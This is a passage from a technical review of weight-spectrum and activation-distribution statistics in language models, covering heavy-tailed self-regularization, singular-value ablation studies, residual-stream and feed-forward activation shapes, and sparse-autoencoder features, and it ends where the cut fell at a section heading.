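Trained matrices often have more than one large singular value. Researchers usually describe the tail of large values using the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$, which are the squared singular values $\lambda = \nu^2$. In a power-law tail, the density of eigenvalues falls like $\lambda^{-\alpha}$, so a smaller $\alpha$ means a heavier tail. The $k$-th largest eigenvalue then falls roughly like $k^{-1/(\alpha-1)}$.

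Such a spectrum is compatible with Gaussian entries because each entry mixes contributions from all the directions:

$$W_{ij}=\sum_k \nu_k\,u_{ik}\,v_{jk}.$$

If the directions are spread over many coordinates and no few of them dominate, the central limit theorem makes this sum nearly Gaussian. For randomly oriented directions, the kurtosis of the entries is approximately

$$3+\frac{6\sum_k\nu_k^4}{\left(\sum_k\nu_k^2\right)^2}.$$

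The table gives the results of this formula for 4096 × 4096 matrices whose eigenvalues all follow a power law. The middle column shows the ratio of the largest singular value to the root mean square of all the singular values.

| Spectrum | Largest singular value, relative to typical size | Kurtosis of entries |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian entries | 2.0 | 3.00 |
| Power law, α = 4 | 3.3 | 3.00 |
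| Power law, α = 2.5 | 9.5 | 3.01 |
| Power law, α = 2 | 21.5 | 3.12 |

Even at $\alpha = 2$, the entries are closer to a Gaussian distribution than to a logistic one (kurtosis 4.2). Shuffling the entries of any of these matrices would produce nearly the Marchenko-Pastur spectrum of the first row. A power-law spectrum therefore doesn't imply heavy-tailed entries, and the near-Gaussian bodies of feed-forward weight distributions are not evidence against learned structure.

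### Heavy-tailed self-regularization

According to Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney's theory of heavy-tailed self-regularization, training creates strong correlations among a layer's weights, which appear as a power-law tail in the spectrum and help the network generalize to new data. *SETOL* (2025) extends the theory and assumes that the parts of a layer that generalize are concentrated in the tail's directions.

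Martin and Mahoney described five phases that a layer's spectrum can pass through. The spectrum first looks random, then spreads slightly past the upper edge of a random spectrum, then develops separate outliers like the one in the example. In the fourth phase, the edge of the random part decays into the outliers, and in the fifth, a power law describes most of the spectrum. They also described a failure case, rank collapse, in which many singular values fall to zero.

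The practical claim is that one can estimate a model's quality from its weights alone, without test data. One chooses a cutoff $\lambda_{\min}$, takes the $n$ eigenvalues above it, and estimates

$$\hat\alpha=1+\frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^n\ln(\lambda_i/\lambda_{\min})}.$$

According to *SETOL*, smaller exponents tend to go with better models, at least between 2 and 6. It treats 2 as a critical value. Below 2, an ideal power law has an infinite mean, and the theory associates such tails with overfitting. When Martin and colleagues compared published vision models from the same group, the exponent's average over layers tracked test accuracy. So did the averages of measures that combine the exponent with the matrix's norm.

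The fitting procedure returns an exponent whether or not the tail follows a power law. In *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) fitted the spectra of 10,000 untrained 512 × 512 layers. These spectra have no power-law tail, yet 16.6% of the layers had exponents between 2 and 6, the "good" range. For 768 × 768 layers, the share was 8%. An exponent in this range for a single layer is therefore weak evidence of training.

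Comparing the power law with other curves does not fully settle whether a spectrum follows one either. *Early-stopping for Transformer model training* (2025) fitted power-law, log-normal and exponential distributions to query, key and value spectra, and identified a tail as heavy if the power law fit better than the exponential. A log-normal could also fit better than an exponential, so this test can show that a tail decays slowly but not that it follows a power law. The range of exponents considered good also varies between papers. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) puts it at 2 to 4 and treats layers above 4 as undertrained. By that standard, the average layer in Pythia-1B, with an exponent of 4.8, would count as undertrained.

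Model size is also a problem because larger models usually perform better and have larger matrices, so any statistic that changes with matrix size will correlate with quality. Martin and Mahoney found a related effect in models from a contest on predicting generalization. Their exponent ranked networks well when all had the same depth but could do poorly when depths were mixed, while measures based on norms did the reverse. This is Simpson's paradox, in which pooling groups hides or reverses a trend found within each one. The result suggests that the exponent is better for comparing training recipes within one architecture than for comparing architectures.

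A good power-law fit is not a sign that a model has reached its best state. In *Diffract*, Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026) trained 1-billion-weight models with the OLMo 2 architecture on 20 to 400 billion tokens. At 20 billion tokens, the spectra of attention heads were beginning to form a power-law tail, as the theory predicts. From 100 billion tokens onward, they developed outliers and several narrow peaks, which neither a power law nor the Marchenko-Pastur law describes. The feed-forward spectra stayed closer to a power law, but the fit got worse as training continued and the models improved.

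### Replacing trained layers with random ones

Mason-Williams and colleagues also tested the exponent on 100 small networks they had trained to classify handwritten digits, with an average accuracy of 96.8%. They replaced one layer at a time, using either the layer's own starting values or new random values from the same distribution.

Resetting any of the three middle hidden layers to its starting values lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. Replacing any layer's values with new random ones reduced accuracy to about chance. The exponents had similar distributions in both conditions, mostly above 6, so they could not show which replacements would severely reduce accuracy.

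The paper repeats the experiment on Pythia-1B, which is possible because the model's starting weights are published. For each type of matrix, the table shows the average next-token accuracy on WikiText-103 when a single matrix of that type is restored to its starting values.

| Restored matrix | Accuracy | Mean exponent of restored matrices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 4.8 (all layers) |
| Fused query-key-value | 42.2% | 29.2 |
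| Attention output | 42.7% | 21.9 |
| Feed-forward input | 33.3% | 25.3 |
| Feed-forward output | 41.1% | 28.1 |

Such replacements lower Pythia's accuracy by 5 to 14 percentage points, so Mason-Williams and colleagues are too generous, at least for Pythia, when they describe the model's function as preserved. The model still keeps most of its accuracy, even though the replaced matrix falls far outside the supposedly good range.

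Another experiment held the singular values fixed and trained only the directions. Networks with exponents of 2 to 6, 10 to 12 and 18 to 20 all reached about 90% accuracy. This is good evidence that a small network does not need a particular exponent to generalize. Accuracy was several points lower than with ordinary training, so training the singular values still helped.

These results rule out the exponent as a general test of how much a model depends on a layer, but they don't rule out a correlation among normally trained models. A high exponent on a replaced layer correctly indicates that the layer is untrained, but it doesn't imply that the whole model is poor.

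A more basic weakness of norms is that they can change while the network's output stays the same. In a network with the ReLU function, which sets negative inputs to zero, multiplying the weights before the function by any positive number and dividing the weights after it by the same number leaves the output unchanged. Mason-Williams and colleagues use this to show that measures based on a spectrum's scale can take almost any value in networks with identical behaviour. The same rescaling works between the up and down matrices of newer feed-forward blocks. Rescaling doesn't change $\alpha$, because $\alpha$ depends only on ratios of eigenvalues.

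### Why might training produce heavy-tailed spectra?

In *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025) try to explain why weight matrices have heavy-tailed spectra when their entries are not heavy-tailed. The absence of heavy-tailed entries rules out independent entries with power-law tails as the cause and counts against multiplicative gradient noise in its usual form.

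They model training as a compromise between lowering the loss $L$ and staying close to the initial distribution $\pi$ of a network's parameters. Training selects the distribution $q$ that minimizes

$$E_q[L]+\tau\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\Vert\,\pi),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $q$ has moved from $\pi$, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how much that distance counts. From this they derive a distribution for feature matrices, such as the matrix of a network's final hidden activations, and from that a distribution for weight spectra.

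The model has three sources of heavy tails: correlations in the data, a low temperature late in training, and limits on the directions that the features can take. These limits weaken eigenvalue repulsion, the tendency of a random matrix's eigenvalues not to lie close together. Repulsion keeps the eigenvalues of an ordinary random matrix fairly evenly spaced inside the Marchenko-Pastur range, and when it weakens, they scatter more widely. The parameter $\kappa$ measures the strength of the repulsion, so it is smaller when the directions are more restricted.

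This shows that heavy-tailed spectra can arise without unusual entries if training behaves like the assumed compromise. It does not show that transformers meet this condition or how much each of the three sources contributes. One could measure those contributions by varying the data and the architecture one at a time.

### Why might spectra predict quality?

Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, take up the second half of the theory. They start from a network's marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the training targets averaged over all possible final-layer weights. Its negative logarithm is the free energy, so a lower free energy means that the network's features suit the data better. Under certain assumptions, they show that one can compare the free energies of models trained on the same data from their final-layer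 weights alone. If $\lambda_1,\ldots,\lambda_m$ are the squared singular values of that layer, and the assumed scale of the weights is chosen optimally,

$$F=\text{constant}+\frac12\ln\frac{\frac1m\sum_i\lambda_i}{\left(\prod_i\lambda_i\right)^{1/m}} .$$

The fraction is the arithmetic mean of the squared singular values divided by their geometric mean. The formula requires squared-error training, a network that reproduces its training targets exactly, and more final features than outputs. Language models meet none of these conditions, because they train on a different loss, do not reach zero error, and usually have far more outputs (vocabulary tokens) than final features (residual coordinates). Wilson and colleagues use an alternative formula when outputs outnumber features, but they acknowledge that it can't be used to compare models of different widths directly.

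The evidence from language models is therefore empirical and limited. Free energy had a correlation of −0.66 with accuracy on LAMBADA across six Pythia models, and −0.77 with accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge and reasoning test, across six Qwen3.5 models. If these are rank correlations, like the one reported for vision models, two unrelated rankings of six models would give correlations at least this strong, positive or negative, about 18% and 10% of the time. The models also range from 410 million to 12 billion weights in Pythia and from 2 billion to 397 billion in Qwen3.5, so size could also predict their accuracy.

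The correlations within single training runs were much higher, at 0.986 for Pythia-1B and 0.965 for Pythia-12B. But two quantities that both improve over training will correlate strongly even if neither causes the other. For these tests, Wilson and colleagues also set the scale using the checkpoint with the lowest test error, so the comparison depended on test data.

It is also unclear whether the formula supports heavier tails. The free energy is lowest when all the singular values are equal, the opposite of a heavy tail. In the simplest version of the theory, the ratio of $\kappa$ to a scale parameter has an optimum, and once a model reaches it, increasing $\kappa$ lowers the free energy. The mean is fixed at that optimum, so the free energy can fall only if the singular values become more equal. Wilson and colleagues found that the Pythia models reached the optimal ratio early and then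 improved as $\kappa$ rose. On this reading, the final-layer spectrum became more even as the models improved.

### Do spectra inherit the statistics of text?

A simpler explanation is that heavy tails come from the text itself. Huang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings*, work out how word frequencies could affect the spectrum. Suppose the $k$-th most common token has probability $p_k$, proportional to $k^{-a}$, and an embedding vector $v_k$ of length 1. The average outer product of the embeddings in a text is

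$$\Sigma=\sum_k p_k\,v_kv_k^\top .$$

If the vectors were exactly perpendicular, each would be an eigenvector of $\Sigma$ with eigenvalue $p_k$. Huang and colleagues assume only that they are nearly perpendicular, and derive a power law for the leading eigenvalues. So the leading singular values of a large batch of embeddings $X$ fall like $k^{-a/2}$.

The effect can pass from the embeddings to the weights through the gradient. For a linear layer with input $X$, the weight gradient is $X^\top G$, where $G$ is the gradient at the layer's output. If the largest singular value of $G$ is at most $M$, the $k$-th singular value of the weight gradient is at most $M$ times that of $X$. Common tokens can therefore produce strong gradient directions, while rare tokens usually produce weak ones.

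This is only an upper bound on one gradient, so it does not give the spectrum of a trained matrix. Training adds up many gradients, and Adam rescales them entry by entry, which can change their singular values. The assumption about the embeddings is also doubtful, because related words tend to have similar vectors. The calculation does not directly apply to later layers, because they receive processed activations.

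Mason-Williams and colleagues measured mean exponents of $\alpha = 4.0$ in GPT-2 Large and $\alpha = 4.8$ in Pythia-1B, so eigenvalues with those exponents fall only about as fast as $k^{-0.33}$ and $k^{-0.26}$. If weight spectra copied word frequencies, with Zipf's usual exponent $a = 1$, the eigenvalues would fall like $1/k$ and $\alpha$ would be close to 2. Text statistics may contribute to the tail, but their exponent does not carry over unchanged to the trained weights.

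Hodgkinson and colleagues add that different architectures trained on the same dataset have different power laws, so data cannot be the only cause. Training one architecture on artificial text with several values of $a$ would measure the contribution of word frequencies more directly.

### Removing singular values a tenth at a time

*Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) tested which parts of the singular value spectrum a model needs. It first compared the weight matrices of BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B with the range of singular values that the Marchenko-Pastur law predicts for random matrices of the same variance. Query matrices had large outliers, while attention output matrices stayed mostly within the predicted range. Feed-forward matrices in Pythia had outliers at both ends of the spectrum.

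Next they checked whether the outliers correspond to something in the data. For each input direction of a matrix, they found the closest principal direction of the activations entering that layer. In a feed-forward matrix of BERT, the largest and smallest singular values had directions with overlaps above 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match. In 768 dimensions, a random direction's best overlap would be about 0.12. Overlaps were much lower for singular values inside the Marchenko-Pastur range.

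One experiment on Pythia-410M measured the importance of singular values by the rise in perplexity when some were removed. For one type of matrix at a time, the singular values were ranked by size and divided into tenths, and one tenth was set to zero in every layer. Perplexity was measured on BookCorpus, a collection of books. Removing the largest tenth raised perplexity the most for every matrix type. In query, key and value matrices, the rise became steadily smaller toward the smallest tenth. In feed-forward matrices, removing the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than removing a tenth from the middle.

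The amount removed cannot explain that last result, because the middle tenths contain more of the matrix's squared norm. Matrix shape probably matters. In a square random matrix, the smallest tenth of singular values lies near zero and holds less than 0.1% of the squared norm. In a random 1,024 by 4,096 matrix, the shape of Pythia-410M's feed-forward matrices, all singular values start well above zero, and the smallest tenth holds about 3%. Training can therefore encode information by shrinking a direction as well as by strengthening one.

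Staats and colleagues also claim that small singular values become important mainly through fine-tuning. When they removed the smallest tenth from BERT before fine-tuning it on yes-or-no questions, accuracy stayed within the variation between five random seeds. When they removed the same share after fine-tuning, accuracy fell sharply. But fine-tuning could repair the damage only when it came after the removal, so a fairer comparison would allow some further training after the later removal. Their Pythia result also shows that small singular values can matter without fine-tuning. They warn that removing small singular values could undo a model's alignment, but these experiments did not test this.

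Training can replace nearly all of a matrix and still leave a random-looking spectrum similar to the initial one. Staats and colleagues describe the attention output matrices as close to their initial state, but Ding compared Pythia's starting and final weights and found that almost nothing of the initial matrices remains.

A network can depend on a weight matrix even when the matrix's spectrum looks random. In a small image classifier, Staats and colleagues froze the first two layers at random values and trained the others, reaching 46% accuracy. Removing the part of the spectrum that held 80% of the summed singular values in those two layers reduced accuracy to chance, because the later layers had learned to use the details of the frozen random matrices. The same removal in a fully trained version lowered accuracy only from 53.5% to about 50%.

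### Deleting the largest directions

The strongest evidence for the large directions comes from Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*. They edited three base models and the instruction-tuned Phi-3-Mini. Before any testing, they chose 9 to 12 consecutive layers of each model based on the layers' spectra, then deleted the top 1% of directions in those layers. For one attention head's query or key matrix, which has 128 directions, this means two directions. The deleted directions held 31% to 41% of the squared norm.

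Deleting so much of a matrix might do damage whichever directions are removed. As a control, the researchers changed each matrix along random directions, using the same singular values as the part deleted in the main experiment. The table shows average scores over five reasoning benchmarks when they edited only the query and key matrices.

| Model | Unedited | Largest directions deleted | Random change of equal size |
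|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.9 | 35.1 | 54.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 57.3 | 34.2 | 54.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66.2 | 38.8 | 62.7 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 54.2 | 32.0 | 51.6 |

Deleting the learned directions hurt performance more than the average of five random changes in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and 18 of the differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The random change leaves the learned directions in place, so the researchers also replaced them with random directions of equal strength. This did substantially more harm than the random change alone, which indicates that performance depends on a matrix's particular large directions and not just on large singular values.

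Further controls ruled out other simple explanations. Scaling the edited matrices back up to their original norm did not help. Llama's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 25.9 points with rescaling and 25.1 without it. The model kept most of its reasoning performance under random changes that matched the deletion's effect on activation size and attention-score variance.

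Deleting the top directions from matrices that don't compute attention scores also hurt performance. When Shihab and colleagues deleted them from the value and output matrices, Llama's GSM8K score fell by 14.7 points. Deleting them from the feed-forward matrices lowered it by 17.2. Editing all the matrices together lowered it by 32.4 points, well below the sum of the separate drops. An appendix gives a joint drop of 34.3 points, which matches none of the main results, so small differences between these figures deserve little weight.

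The query and key edit that lowered the GSM8K score by 25 points affected ordinary text prediction much less, raising WikiText perplexity by only 0.10. Scores fell from 73.6 to 61.8 on a test of tracking which person or object a word refers to, but only from 76.8 to 74.9 on a commonsense test. Shihab and colleagues suggest that the large query and key directions help attention retrieve the right earlier token. Deleting them did spread attention more evenly and made the model attach values to the wrong items more often, though these measurements do not prove that one change caused the other.

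The same study helps explain why a head's combined query-key matrix can have heavier-tailed entries than either factor. Shihab and colleagues measured the effective number of directions, $(\sum_k\nu_k^2)^2/\sum_k\nu_k^4$, in these products and found medians of 5.5 to 7.4, depending on the model. By the earlier formula, the entries of a matrix with so few effective directions would have an excess kurtosis of about 1, even if the directions were randomly oriented.

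This study provides little evidence about small singular values, because the weakest 1% of directions held less than 0.1% of the squared norm and deleting them would change the matrix very little. The result is compatible with Staats and colleagues' finding that the smallest tenth of singular values matters in feed-forward matrices.

### Learning without changing the spectrum

Borodin and colleagues took OLMo 2 models that had finished their main training and trained them further on mathematics, instructions, code or general text. This changed the directions in the weight matrices but left the singular values almost the same. When the researchers restored the old singular values and kept the new directions, the models performed just as well, so the improvement in mathematics, for example, did not depend on the small changes to the singular values.

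They also examined the matrix of differences between the weights before and after the additional training. Dropping up to half of this matrix's singular values, starting with the smallest, caused no significant loss of quality. What these models learned in the additional training was therefore concentrated in the stronger directions of the weight change. These may differ from the strongest directions of the weight matrix itself, because a change can rotate existing directions without making any of them larger.

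## How are activations distributed?

Different kinds of activations in a language model have different distributions. The coordinates of the residual stream, pooled together, form a bell curve with somewhat heavier tails than a Gaussian's. Feed-forward neurons that use the ReLU function are exactly zero on most tokens, but most current models use other functions, and their neurons are almost never exactly zero. Features extracted by dictionary learning are inactive on nearly all tokens and take a range of values on the rest. A residual stream coordinate can still have a bell-shaped distribution because it can be the sum of many such features.

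### Residual-stream coordinates

In its survey of GPT-2, Conjecture collected the residual-stream values of a whole text sequence into one histogram per block. In GPT-2 Medium, the histograms for blocks 0 and 10 looked nearly Gaussian, apart from a few extreme outliers. Conjecture thought the central limit theorem could partly explain this, since each value is the sum of many contributions.

A researcher later checked the claim by fitting a range of curves to three GPT-2 models and to Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. The text was machine-written, with 200 sentences for each combination of ten subjects and twelve attributes, such as tone or language. For every combination and layer, the researcher pooled all the values and recorded the best-fitting curve. In Pythia, the logistic or one of two similar distributions fit best in 85% of cases, and a t-distribution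 with 2 to 3.7 degrees of freedom fit best in 7.4%. In another 4.7%, the best fit was either the generalized normal, a family that includes the Gaussian, or a curve with a Gaussian centre and one power-law tail. In GPT-2, a t-distribution with few degrees of freedom fit best in 37% of cases, and the logistic family in most of the others.

These fits are good evidence that the pooled activations are not Gaussian, but little evidence about how any single coordinate is distributed. Pooling Gaussians of different widths produces heavy tails, as it does for weights, so the histogram could look logistic even if each coordinate were Gaussian. Pooling may also explain the small extra peaks the researcher found on either side of the main one. In GPT-2 Small, each of the 768 coordinates supplies 0.13% of the values, and an outlier dimension, a coordinate whose average is far from zero, can form a small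 peak by itself.

The final layer of Pythia-160M was an exception, because its activation distribution had two almost perfectly symmetric peaks. The same model's unembedding weights split into a positive and a negative group late in training, and its final residual vectors point in similar directions for different tokens. If all tokens share a large offset whose coordinates are each near $+b$ or $-b$, the pooled histogram will have two peaks even though each coordinate's own histogram has only one. Subtracting each coordinate's average over tokens before pooling would test this explanation.

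Studies of newer models give a similar picture, although they word it differently. *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (2024) describes the vectors entering attention and feed-forward blocks as Gaussian-like. *Expected Attention* (2025) agrees for the states before feed-forward blocks, with the addition of a few heavy-tailed outliers. But *RDQ* (2026) reports that 27 of the 32 layers in LLaMA-3-8B failed a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test of normality, and shows one layer with two peaks. (It also lists six layers that passed, so one of the counts is wrong.)

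A distribution can fail such a test and still be close to Gaussian. For example, the cumulative curve of a logistic distribution stays within 0.023 of that of a Gaussian with the same variance. About 3,600 values are enough for the test to detect this difference, and a single token in LLaMA-3-8B has 4,096 coordinates. With a large enough sample, the test would also detect much smaller differences.

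The shape of the distribution can also depend on where the model gets its answer. According to *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024), the residual stream of Llama-2-7B is more lopsided from layer 17 onward when the model answers from a passage in the prompt than when it answers from stored knowledge. The outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks did not show this pattern.

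### Why the shape depends on direction

We can measure residual vectors along any direction, not just the coordinate axes. Projecting each token's residual vector $h$ onto a unit vector $v$ gives one number per token, $\langle v,h\rangle$, so each direction has its own histogram.

Suppose a feature has the value 1 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest. Along the feature's own direction, and with nothing else present, the histogram has one spike at 0 and a tiny one at 1. For a share $p$ of active tokens, the excess kurtosis is

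$$\kappa=\frac{1-6p(1-p)}{p(1-p)},$$

which is about 95 for $p=0.01$. Now take a direction that picks up this feature and 100 others like it, all independent and equally strong. The excess kurtosis of an equal mixture of $N$ such features is $\kappa/N$, so it drops to 0.94. The total kurtosis is then 3.9, slightly less than that of a logistic distribution.

The mixture is still not smooth, because none of the 101 features is active on 36% of tokens. With 10,000 features, about 100 are active on a typical token, the excess kurtosis falls to 0.01, and the histogram is a bell curve. The distribution of activations along a random direction therefore tends toward a Gaussian in a model with many features, but getting close may take thousands of them.

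Other features usually add some interference along a feature's direction. If the interference has a standard deviation of 0.1, the feature in the example produces a small second hump at 1. At 0.5, the hump merges into the main peak and leaves only a longer right tail. The same kind of on-off feature can therefore produce either a skewed histogram or one with two peaks.

In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) compared three kinds of direction in GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. They took the residual vectors of a million tokens, scaled each vector to length 1, and calculated the excess kurtosis of the vectors' projections onto each direction. Projections onto random directions were close to Gaussian, those onto directions from sparse autoencoders (a form of dictionary learning) had heavier tails, and those onto directions from independent component analysis had the heaviest.

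That order is partly a product of the method, because independent component analysis searches for the least Gaussian directions. The result is still informative, since if the vectors formed a Gaussian cloud, every direction would be Gaussian and the search would find only chance deviations. Scaling the vectors also matters, because without it, a few tokens with enormous activations could give even random directions heavy tails.

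Some of the least Gaussian directions have an obvious meaning. In GPT-2 Small, one direction in layer 0 responds to the word "after" and has an excess kurtosis of 298. Another in layer 10 responds to video game language and has an excess kurtosis of 31. If these were pure on-off features, then by the formula above they would be active on about 0.3% and 2.8% of tokens, so kurtosis partly measures how rarely a feature is active.

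Liu and Han also measured how much preceding text a direction needs before it responds as it does in full context. Directions with higher kurtosis tended to need less, with rank correlations of −0.41 to −0.50 across the three models. This may be why earlier work found high-kurtosis features easier to explain, since their trigger is often a single word or short phrase that a reader can easily see.

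### Feed-forward neurons

A feed-forward neuron's activation also starts as a projection of the residual stream, but a nonlinear function then changes its distribution. In older models this function was often ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Li and colleagues reported in 2022 that few neurons in ReLU transformers are active on any one token, even though nothing in ordinary training explicitly rewards zeros.

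In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-weight model whose gates use ReLU. On average, 911 of the 5,632 neurons in a block were active, so 84% were at zero, though the paper describes this as "more than 20% sparsity". *Stochastic activations* (2025) compares ReLU with SiLU, a smooth alternative, in another 1.5-billion-weight model. *BitSparse* (2026) covers two models that use the square of ReLU, which is zero for the same inputs as ReLU.

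| Model | Function | Neurons exactly at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B model, Cetin and colleagues | ReLU | 84% |
| 1.5B model, *Stochastic activations* | ReLU | 94.8% |
| 1.5B model, *Stochastic activations* | SiLU | almost none |
| Modded-NanoGPT, 162M | squared ReLU | 82% |
| Nemotron-H-8B | squared ReLU | 92.7% |

Training produces only some of these zeros. With random starting weights, a neuron's input is equally likely to be positive or negative, so about half of the neurons should output zero. In the Modded-NanoGPT model, the share of zeros started near 50% and quickly rose to 82%.

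A mild penalty on the sum of activation magnitudes makes zeros far more common. When Cetin and colleagues added one, fewer than 30 of the 5,632 neurons remained active on average, while average accuracy on seven tasks fell only from 46.4% to 46.2%. The number of active neurons varied widely between tokens, and the token that activated the most neurons in a layer often activated more than ten times the layer's mean. Fragments of web addresses and words such as "doesn", which make the next token easy to predict, activated few neurons. "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activated many, as did the first tokens of a text.

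#### Gated models with smooth functions

Most current models use SiLU or GELU instead of ReLU, and combine it with a gate. If $g$ and $u$ are the outputs of the gate and up matrices for one neuron, its activation with SiLU is

$$h=u\cdot\frac{g}{1+e^{-g}} .$$

SiLU is exactly zero only at $g=0$. As $g$ decreases from zero, SiLU dips to about −0.28 and then approaches zero, so a neuron that ReLU would set to zero still contributes a little. This is why almost none of the SiLU model's activations are exactly zero.

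The number of activations counted as near zero depends on the threshold. *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* describes the values inside attention and feed-forward blocks as Laplacian-like, with a sharp peak at zero. In an exact Laplace distribution, 13% of values lie within a tenth of a standard deviation of zero, compared with 8% in a Gaussian. With that threshold, a gated model has far fewer inactive neurons than a ReLU model.

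The same paper notes that multiplying a Gaussian vector by an independent Gaussian matrix gives a generalized Laplace distribution, but that real weights and activations are not independent. In a wide model, this effect is far too weak to explain the shape. For vectors of length $d$, the result has a kurtosis of $3(1+2/d)$, which is 3.0015 when $d$ is 4,096, compared with 6 for a Laplace distribution. In feed-forward blocks, the gate is a more likely cause, because it multiplies two values together, and the product of two independent Gaussian numbers has a kurtosis of 9 and a sharp peak at zero. Values inside attention blocks need another explanation, perhaps differences in scale between heads.

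Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, measured how many activations can be set to zero with little loss of accuracy. For each token, they kept the activations with the largest magnitudes, enough to make up a chosen share of the total magnitude, and zeroed the rest. They lowered that share until average accuracy fell by 1%. In 13 pretrained Gemma, LLaMA and Qwen models, they could zero 44% to 74% of the feed-forward neurons' activations. The percentage was generally higher in larger models.

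These percentages measure how much zeroing the models tolerate, not how many neurons are inactive. Zeroing the smaller half of a vector's values by magnitude removes only 7% of its squared length if the values are Gaussian and 3% if they are Laplace. A model could therefore tolerate losing half its activations even if they were not unusually concentrated at zero. Szatkowski and colleagues' results support this reading, since the models also tolerated losing 28% to 54% of the values entering the feed-forward blocks, where the distribution is closer to Gaussian.

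#### Neurons that never fire

Some ReLU neurons, called dead neurons, stay at zero on every text that researchers try. Voita and colleagues described them in 2023 in OPT, a family of ReLU models. Whether a neuron counts as dead depends on the sample. For example, a neuron that fires once in ten million tokens has a 90% chance of appearing dead in a test on one million.

*Stochastic activations* instead identifies dead neurons from their weights, so its definition does not depend on the choice of text. In its ReLU model, a large fraction of the neurons had incoming weight rows with norms less than a thousandth of the average. Such neurons contribute almost nothing even when their input is positive.

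Weight decay is a simple possible explanation for the tiny rows. If a ReLU neuron is at zero on every token in a batch, the gradient is zero for all its incoming and outgoing weights, and only decay acts on them. With learning rate $\eta$ and decay $\lambda$, the weights take about $6.9/(\eta\lambda)$ steps to shrink to a thousandth of their size. For the earlier example values of 0.0003 and 0.1, that is 230,000 steps, so the neuron would have to stop activating early in a long run or train at a higher rate. The suppressed channels in Qwen, with weights about a tenth of the usual size, could be a milder version of this, though a smooth gate does not normally cut off the gradient completely.

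Dead neurons waste capacity, and Cetin and colleagues report preliminary evidence that reducing their number improves very sparse models. The share of dead neurons is harder to determine in current gated models, because their activations are almost never exactly zero and any count requires a threshold.

The change of activation function may also have affected what neurons do. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) recounts that Voita and colleagues found neurons in OPT's early layers that detect a specific token and then suppress it. In GPT-2, neurons that weaken the direction they respond to are also most common in early layers, but in gated models they appear mainly in later layers. Results from ReLU models may therefore not apply to current models, even where the activations look similarly sparse.

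#### Sparse neurons can have several meanings

A neuron that rarely fires can still respond to several different things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time and found that neurons still responded to unrelated inputs. They explain this with a model that has a single on-off neuron and must distinguish four equally common situations, each followed by a different token.

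If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model predicts that token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens in the other three situations. Its average loss is $\tfrac34\ln 3\approx 0.82$. If the neuron fires in two of the situations, the model always guesses between two tokens, and its loss is $\ln 2\approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. This is one reason researchers look for features in combinations of neurons.

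### Features found by dictionary learning

Dictionary learning looks for a large set of directions from which any activation vector can be approximated by adding up a few, each scaled by its own strength. A sparse autoencoder does this with a small network that assigns each direction a nonnegative strength. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength.

For an activation vector $x$, an offset $b$, directions $d_i$ of length 1 and strengths $f_i$, the quantity it minimizes is

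$$\Big\lVert x-b-\sum_i f_i d_i\Big\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i ,$$

where $\lambda$ now sets the weight of the sparsity penalty. Bricken and colleagues applied this to the 512 feed-forward neurons of a one-layer transformer and studied one dictionary of 4,096 features in detail.

#### Is an active feature simply on?

One of these features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. Stronger activations indicate Arabic script more reliably. When the feature is barely active, only 25% of the tokens are in Arabic script, compared with 98% when the activation is above 5.

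Reading this feature as a yes-or-no variable therefore requires a threshold. With a threshold of zero, about one detection in five is wrong. Raising the threshold to 5 makes nearly all detections correct but excludes Arabic text that activates the feature more weakly. The feature also misses some Arabic text at any threshold, including the prefix "al-", which activates a different feature.

A threshold also discards information that affects the model's output. In a one-layer model, a feature's effect on the scores of possible next tokens is roughly proportional to how strongly it activates. When Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic feature from passages, predictions changed more where it had been stronger. Weak activations usually affect the output less, whatever they mean.

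A single well-studied feature in a small model cannot show that all features are graded. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that feature activations often have several peaks, especially in early layers, though it calls this anecdotal. Several peaks would mean that some features have more than one preferred value. For instance, a feature might respond at different strengths to different words, and treating it as simply on or off would hide that difference.

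Another way to test whether a feature's strength carries information is to force every feature to be 0 or 1 and measure what is lost. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) found that this increased the reconstruction error, so the strengths did carry information. The binary features were easier to interpret by the usual scores, but more of them were active extremely often and had no clear meaning. After an adjustment for frequency, ordinary features scored slightly better.

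*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) reports no significant difference in reconstruction error between its binary method and the alternatives it tested. The underlying features could still be graded, because a binary dictionary can reproduce one graded feature using several on-off features. For example, three on-off features with contributions of 1, 2 and 4 can together represent every whole number from 0 to 7.

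#### What the sparsity penalty does to the histogram

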